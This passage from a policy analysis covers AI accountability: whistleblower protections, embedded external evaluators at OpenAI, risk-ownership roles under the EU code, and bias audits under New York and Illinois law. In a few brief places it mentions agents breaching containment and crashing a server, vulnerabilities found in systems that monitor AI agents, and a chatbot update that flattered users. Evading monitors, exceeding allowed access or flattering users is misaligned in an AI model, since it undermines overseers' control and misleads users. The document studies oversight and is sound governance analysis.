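| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators or Congress | Covered |

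SB 53 adopts part of what the "right to warn" signatories wanted. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A safety researcher's warning can therefore reach the directors even if the CEO has rejected it, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee. If the researcher is fired and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

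SB 53's protection is narrow. It does not cover an engineer who works on payments and happens to see a dangerous test result. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a breach of the law, but usually not if she reports a public danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also excludes many serious harms, because its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. An employee who had called the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge account against her managers' wishes could not have relied on a law like SB 53.

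The EU whistleblower directive covers more people but fewer subjects. Someone may go to the press if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. In either case, they need reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law. The AI Act eases this limit by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who thinks a company has ignored such a risk can often describe that as a breach.

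Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it went to a Senate committee. It would cover dangers that break no law and, unlike California's law, would not require them to be catastrophic. In their October 2026 letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, a promise they would have had little need for if the bill had become law.

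None of these laws or proposals treats a report to a private evaluator as a protected disclosure. An employee who reports a danger to METR instead of the attorney general may have no legal protection, even if METR understands the problem better. The EU directive offers a partial solution because it lets a company appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel, and a developer could choose an evaluator for that job.

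### On what terms evaluators get in

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an ordinary API shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, who signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing. Results from testing an unreleased model were confidential until OpenAI released the model to the general public. An evaluator whose warning persuaded OpenAI never to release a model would therefore need the company's permission to tell anyone why.

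OpenAI approved several critical examinations of its models for publication, including reports by the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. It offered to pay all its evaluators, and the payment never depended on the results. It also changed a risk test for its open-weight models after outside reviewers criticised the method, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other suggestions. However, it gave no public reply to the ethics advisers who opposed ChatGPT's erotic mode.

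A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

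In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. Critics thought the terms fell short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

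If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But if worried employees have to wait for the company's approval, the evaluators do not give them a second route for warnings.

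Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce wrote that the access was not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

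Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, so the public will not learn of problems in them. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report, including those results. The evaluators can also take a dispute directly to the committee, which keeps this route partly independent of the executives.

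*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from demanding that a finding be cut merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but the most useful remarks, about concerns that employees have not yet tested, may stay private.

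Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire reportedly turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Its help may make models safer, but it does not give people outside OpenAI a full second route for warnings.

No public rule requires OpenAI to continue these pilots. Transluce's agreement lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a term of four months for its team of six. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce does not say who may end its pilot early. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, so in practice it could stop the work by withdrawing them. US law, by contrast, gives government inspectors access to nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses whether or not the owners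 like their findings.

Access also doesn't give evaluators power over the product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Transluce describes no right to delay a launch or a training run. Its strongest tools are a report to the directors and a public statement about what it could not examine.

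Outside evaluators can raise warnings by publishing their findings. A METR report in November found that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, and NPR reported that this finding led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Their warning could reach legislators even if Anthropic's managers disagreed with it.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

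Companies have strong security reasons to limit what employees and evaluators disclose. Describing how a model monitor works can help someone evade it, and details of a model's design are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Evaluators who work on site may also see secrets unrelated to their task. OpenAI had particular reason to worry in autumn 2026, because weeks before the dismissals the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

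Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these risks but argue that companies can manage them by supervising evaluators, checking their backgrounds, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take off site. They also point out that on-site access can be more secure than sending sensitive material to evaluators elsewhere. Much of the case for secrecy therefore supports letting evaluators work on site under strict rules rather than keeping them out.

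Some restrictions on outside evaluators have little to do with security. Developers may fear that an evaluator will discover misconduct that exposes them to lawsuits or bad publicity, which gives outsiders more reason to look. Under one proposal, developers would have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether a removal affects the conclusions. The proposal also calls for detailed public reports at least every three months and for taking the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

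Delaying publication can resolve some of the remaining conflict. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws so that they can fix them before attackers learn the details, but it preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research on flaws. A few weeks' delay is reasonable when engineers can repair the fault in that time. As Transluce describes it, OpenAI's ban on publishing results from internal-only models has no end date. A company may use such a model for months to write its code and run its experiments without ever releasing it.

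## Giving each risk a named owner inside the company

An employee or outside evaluator can take a warning past a manager who ignores it, but someone inside the company still has to act on it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update did not identify who had weighed the testers' doubts. At Cruise, nobody had the job of making sure regulators knew about the dragging. A company can avoid this confusion by naming an owner for each risk in advance, provided it also gives that person the power, information and time to deal with it.

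Much of the writing on AI accountability leaves out the named owner. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of applications built on large language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who should review an output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it. Researchers also justified most of the safeguards in these studies by argument, and few measured whether the safeguards worked.

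### Four responsibilities in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of the most capable models, which may pose systemic risks. These range from major accidents to loss of control over a model and help with building weapons of mass destruction, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Under Commitment 8 of the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign must allocate four responsibilities.

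| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces its risks | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, and managers below them |
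| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit, with a supporting team and outside auditors where appropriate |

A developer that adopts all four arrangements in the right-hand column normally counts as having met this part of the commitment. It may organise itself differently, but it still has to allocate the same four responsibilities. A smaller company can give oversight to a single director and let its board review the risk process from time to time.

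The owner of a risk is the person who can change the product by slowing the training, adding a safeguard or holding back the launch. She also has targets to meet, which gives her a reason to play down the risk, so another executive monitors her and the auditors check them both.

In the medicine chatbot example, the head of medical safety had to answer for a product he could not delay, while the vice-president who could delay it never saw the tester's form. Under the code's design, the vice-president would own the risk of wrong doses and the head of medical safety would monitor how she handled it. Not having seen the form would no longer excuse her, because finding out would be part of her job.

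Commitment 8 also requires the company's leadership to oversee whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received the computing power it had been promised. Developers must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, but doesn't require any particular sign.

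Other parts of the code give the owners a decision to make. A developer may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. By the time it releases the model, it normally has to send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement, lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's public posts about Astra did not mention who decided to proceed. A report under the code should at least describe to the AI Office how the company made that decision.

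On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, where it found the greatest need for clarification. It also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for allocating the roles.

The analysis is based on the purpose of the rules as well as their wording, including the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. That approach would count against a company that gave someone the title of chief risk officer but no staff or access to test results. The analysis also allows for proportionality, so a small developer should not need the same arrangements as Google.

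### Three lines of defence

The code's design closely follows a model that banks call the three lines of defence. NTMA's *Risk Management* describes how Ireland's state treasury agency uses it. The business areas own their risks and manage them day to day. Risk and compliance staff independently review and challenge this work, and internal auditors assess whether the whole system is sound. In the code's terms, these roles are ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The board receives reports from the others and has oversight.

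The origins of the three lines of defense model are obscure, according to Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). International banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and the model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which risk management failures had helped cause. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it by 2022.

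Jonas Schuett, who also worked on the study of ethics boards, proposed how AI companies could fill each line. A research lead or product manager would own the risks of a particular project, and an executive such as the chief technology officer would have ultimate responsibility. He advised against splitting that responsibility between executives, because doing so can dilute it. The code, however, allows several executives to own systemic risks.

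Schuett also placed legal staff in the first line if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies, and in the second if they only write opinions. Applying that distinction to Meta's chatbot rules would have made it clearer whether a lawyer who signed them was approving the rules or only confirming that they broke no statute.

He also argued that companies should generally not give the second line's duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That advice looks dated now that safety staff at OpenAI assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a researcher may still believe her job ends when she reports a result, whereas the monitoring role requires her to ask what the risk's owner did about it.

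There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. In the closest research, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The sample was small, and the survey measured only managers' perceptions. Banks that used the model still had scandals, though some may have applied it badly. Randomised trials of how companies organise themselves are hard to run, so stronger evidence may never be available.

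Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that companies need this third line because managing the risks is difficult. Dangerous abilities can appear unnoticed, and a company can do little to stop a released model from causing harm, so errors in its risk management matter a great deal. He also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it.

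A developer must also decide how its auditors will work, a subject that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers in detail. The developer has to choose how far the audit goes beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information the auditors see, and whether to employ them or hire an outside firm. An outside firm may be more independent but also a greater security risk. If auditors visit only once a year, they may examine the approval of a model that the company has already replaced.

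### The GPT-4o update with the roles filled

The same division of four responsibilities would work for an ordinary product risk. OpenAI could have assigned them before April 2025, when it released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The code's rules were not yet in force, and a flattering chatbot may not count as a systemic risk, because developers identify for themselves which risks are systemic beyond a fixed list.

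The executive in charge of ChatGPT would have owned the risk. She would have received the testers' remark that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and she would have had to write down why she considered the update acceptable. She would probably have cited the A/B test, in which users seemed to like the update.

An executive outside product and research would have read her reasons. He could have challenged the evidence, since users' ratings had also shaped the model's training, and asked why no launch test covered sycophancy. The code doesn't give the owner a veto, so if he had disagreed, he would have needed to go to the CEO or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could delay a release.

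The committee might not have expected the question. OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and an update to an existing model could easily not count as one. The code partly addresses this by requiring a company to revise its report before releasing a deliberate change to a model that seriously undermines its earlier justification. But someone first has to recognise that the change matters, and the owner thought she was improving the chatbot's personality.

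After the rollback, internal auditors would have asked why the researchers studying emotional reliance had no part in the launch process. They could also have checked whether OpenAI was keeping the promises it made afterwards. They would have reported their findings to the board, so it would no longer have had to rely on the executives' own account.

Even with all this in place, the update might still have launched. Staff had talked about sycophancy for some time, but a risk has no owner until someone lists it. The testers did not name the fault and the numbers were favourable, so an honest and careful executive could have approved the launch anyway. The monitoring executive also depends on what the product team shows him. Critics of the three lines model have noticed the same weakness in banks.

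OpenAI could have reduced the first problem by making one person responsible for every risk not assigned to anyone else, and letting that person demand one extra test before a launch. That person would sometimes delay a good product because of a hunch. But in April 2025, spending a few days testing whether the model agreed too readily with its users would have been much less trouble than withdrawing it after the launch.

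### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has assigned more of these powers in writing than it has shown being used. In May 2024, as it was starting to train its next frontier model, it announced a board Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The CEO, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's four members. OpenAI later made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee could then delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

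In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit. Before allowing this, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards or halt a release. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that his remit was broad: "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here" (Fortune, 2025). He said it also covered chatbots that harm people's mental health, so a proposal for another GPT-4o update should fall within it.

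The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the executives were willing to accept.

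CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. This is therefore good evidence that a warning from staff can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the committee can.

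The coalition doubts that the committee has the capacity to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet done so. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has announced that Paul Christiano is joining its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he should need less help than most directors to understand technical disputes.

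The committee's position during the Hugging Face break-in is unclear. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by its agents to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Under the European code, the risk's owner would also have managed the response, so the advice of 27 June should have reached an executive who had to accept or reject it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

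In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the European code and California's SB 53. It assigns responsibility differently from the company's Preparedness Framework. According to the coalition, it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role and largely applies to models that OpenAI releases to the public. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, so the panel whose duties it described in most detail appears in the Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force. It matters which document names the person in charge because, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, legislators increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.

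OpenAI decided in July 2026 to put safety and research under one vice-president, but the code recommends keeping the executive who monitors risks out of research. OpenAI can still follow that recommendation if another executive monitors the risks. If the head of safety did the monitoring and reported to the vice-president, she would be supervising her own boss.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, an employee who believed that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved inadequate safeguards could have complained anonymously only to that same officer. Anthropic's outside trust is closer to the independent council that the code allows, but the company needs the trust's approval for a risk report only in some cases.

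Google's decision to move its responsibility team from DeepMind to the global affairs division fits the code's separation of monitoring from research. The team's ability to monitor depends on another part of the commitment, which requires the company to give the team information.

### How British banks make managers answerable

The code binds companies, and an executive who neglects a risk faces only whatever consequences her employer chooses. British banking law also regulates individual managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers before they start work, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff whose work could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

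If the bank breaks a rule in an area that one of these managers is responsible for, the regulators can act against that manager personally. They can do so only if they can show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably have been expected to take.

It's difficult to tell from the number of penalties whether a rule like this works. If regulators punish few managers, the threat may have made managers careful, or regulators may be reluctant to bring cases. A better measure would be whether managers ask more questions before they approve something, but that is harder to count.

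The regime would be hard to apply to AI companies. A bank manager can cite decades of practice to show that she took reasonable steps, whereas most technical standards for testing AI have not been written. A regulator would also need enough expertise to approve or reject a head of research. But an AI law could borrow the statement of responsibilities without the personal penalties. The tester of the medicine chatbot would then know whom to write to, and a regulator investigating a wrong dose would know whom to interview first.

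### Scapegoats and paperwork

Named owners can become scapegoats. The paralegal who filed Cruise's reports to the road safety regulator was, in one sense, their owner. The reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and it would have been easy to blame him, though he didn't know about the dragging and had no authority over the lawyers and engineers who did. The European code lets executives delegate parts of their responsibility to managers, who could end up in the same position.

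The best way to protect a risk owner is to make sure that her responsibility never exceeds her power. Before naming an owner, a company can ask what she could stop, whose information she may see, and who must answer her objections. If she can't stop anything, her boss should be the owner. Once she has reported a danger in writing, responsibility for the next decision should move up to whoever received the report. Leaving the post unfilled would not protect junior staff, since the person nearest the machine often takes the blame anyway.

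Personal responsibility may also lead people to hide their doubts, since an executive could lose her career over a wrong approval. The British test of reasonable steps encourages her to write them down, because a record that she raised a problem and asked for more tests is her best defence. Companies can reinforce this by punishing concealment much more severely than an honest mistake.

Critics of the three lines also complain that the model replaces judgement with bureaucracy and gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes two of its historians: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Second-line staff typically track the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the percentage of staff trained, which can add to the false sense of security. A company can train everyone without changing any of its products, and the number of incidents will fall if people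 stop reporting them.

The important judgements may not appear in the paperwork. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make a choice when they decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. No one requires companies to disclose these as choices or answer for them. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose.

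The code partly meets this objection by requiring developers to list the conditions under which their justification would fail. The owner of the medicine chatbot could write that the risk of a wrong dose is acceptable because a nurse approves every answer and catches at least 18 of every 20 planted errors. In the trial described earlier the nurse caught 15, so the owner could not honestly sign that sentence, and anyone who had both documents could see why. They could not have checked a general statement that "appropriate human oversight is in place" in the same way.

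She could still have chosen 12 instead of 18. Internal auditors can check that the trial took place and that she reported the result correctly, but they can't calculate how many missed overdoses are tolerable. She would have to defend that number to the board committee, which should include someone who understands what happens to a baby given too much fever medicine.

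## Independent audits and their limits

If the owner of the medicine chatbot signs a statement that nurses catch 18 of every 20 planted errors, but a nurse caught only 15 in the trial, internal auditors can spot the contradiction. But they report to the company's directors, so parents, hospitals and regulators won't find out unless the directors tell them.

An independent auditor from outside the company compares the evidence (the nurse's 15) with the company's promise (18) and with the rule the company has to follow, such as a law on human oversight. Then she reports any mismatch to a body that can act on it. She doesn't have to wait for a warning. If the release form gives only a pass rate, she can ask for the tester's notes, which show that all the wrong doses were for young babies.

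The outside evaluators given access by OpenAI and Anthropic mostly look for faults in models and in the systems that monitor them. An auditor may conclude that a model is safe but that the company is at fault for skipping a test it had promised to run.

### The stages of an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a method for auditing an AI product inside the company before launch. Most of them worked at Google. Their audit has five stages:

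1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's effects on society.
2. **Mapping.** They list who built each part, interview those people, and start a table of the ways the product could fail, a tool they borrow from aerospace engineering.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the records that the engineers should have kept, such as where the data came from and what the model is meant to do. If a record is missing, they can make the engineers write it.
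4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file everything so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. About 78% of the people in its training photos are 45 or younger, so it may work less well for older customers. The company can add more varied photos before launch. The other is a tool that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

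The interviews are most useful for checking handoffs. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to look for what the measurements leave out, and the chatbot's tester could tell them about the babies. But the researchers did not measure whether such audits prevent harm. They also warn that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become reputation management.

According to Raji and colleagues, outside auditors can usually see only a model's answers, often after launch, and not its training data or earlier versions. They need a contract or a law that gives them more access. They also have to choose the records themselves and rerun some of the tests, since a company could select only the records and results that make it look good.

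Outside auditors also need criteria that people beyond the company accept. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows how to turn a law into such criteria, using New York City's rules on hiring software. It treats sound governance and a risk assessment as prerequisites for the bias calculation the law requires.

### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have measured the effects of New York's Local Law 144 more thoroughly than those of any other law requiring AI audits. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use it.

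The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal officials generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

The city's law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity the auditor finds. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although it might then face a claim under federal discrimination law.

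Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, two shops might use the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20%. The second gives the interview 40%, and the score and references 30% each. Only the first shop needs an audit, although a biased score could keep an applicant from getting the job at either one.

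For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used the kind of software it covers, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have emailed their notices or posted their audits where the students didn't find them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

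An employer whose audit shows a poor result has a financial reason not to publish it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the person suing.

The law relies on job seekers to avoid employers whose audits show bias, which is hard for people who need work. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could do more, since it enforces discrimination law. But the city keeps no central collection of the reports, so the Commission's officials would have to search employers' websites as the students did.

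### What the published audits showed

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

Many of the figures were unreliable. In 83% of audits, the auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the calculation. If 20 more applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex, the published impact ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and the true ratio 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio 1.

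Gerchick and colleagues found that, among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the true impact ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to cast doubt on a reassuring result.

The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, or use test data when there are too few real applicants. Some auditors used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the software treats anyone. Combining data can hide bias, since software that favours men for one job and women for another may look fair on average. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits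 and still discriminate by race and role.

One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its checks even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Companies with bad results may not have published them, so readers can't tell whether the auditor was lenient.

### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found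 at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

Both offices had the same documents, so poor access cannot explain the difference. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Many complaints also never reached the department. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

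The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures, better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now has more money, more staff and a new analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

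The results up to mid-2025 therefore show how the law worked with a weak enforcer, and a stronger one may make it more effective. Better staff can reject audits based on random numbers, but they will find it harder to catch an employer that gives its software a 30% weight on paper and follows the software's ranking in practice, unless they can see how managers make decisions.

### Illinois and the frontier developers

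Illinois avoided New York City's problem with scope. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act requires audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and a company would find it hard to argue that it falls below that threshold when it doesn't. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The frontier AI laws of California and New York State require no audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

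Under Illinois's AI safety law, the developer chooses its auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act also requires screening for conflicts of interest. But an auditor who reports a serious breach may still lose next year's contract, and the developer would choose the replacement.

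The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial accounting, where auditors have had decades to agree on such standards. Nobody has comparable standards for judging whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate, and the delays to Europe's AI standards show that agreeing on them is slow.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits it to the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditors examine the risks of models and the measures against them. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, an auditor could work mostly from documents and interviews, but under Crowell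 & Moring's she would also need to study the models.

Each developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor can hold a developer only to what it chose to promise. An audit could still have helped when OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to the tests could have examined OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy and interpreted the disputed clause independently of OpenAI.

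According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must write a report that describes whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, so the findings should reach people other than the directors. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit duty, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

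### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit that finds no problems.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden models | $300,000–$600,000 |
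| 2 | Several months; test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
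| 4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of the computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Transluce spent six weeks at OpenAI, about as long as a first-level audit takes.

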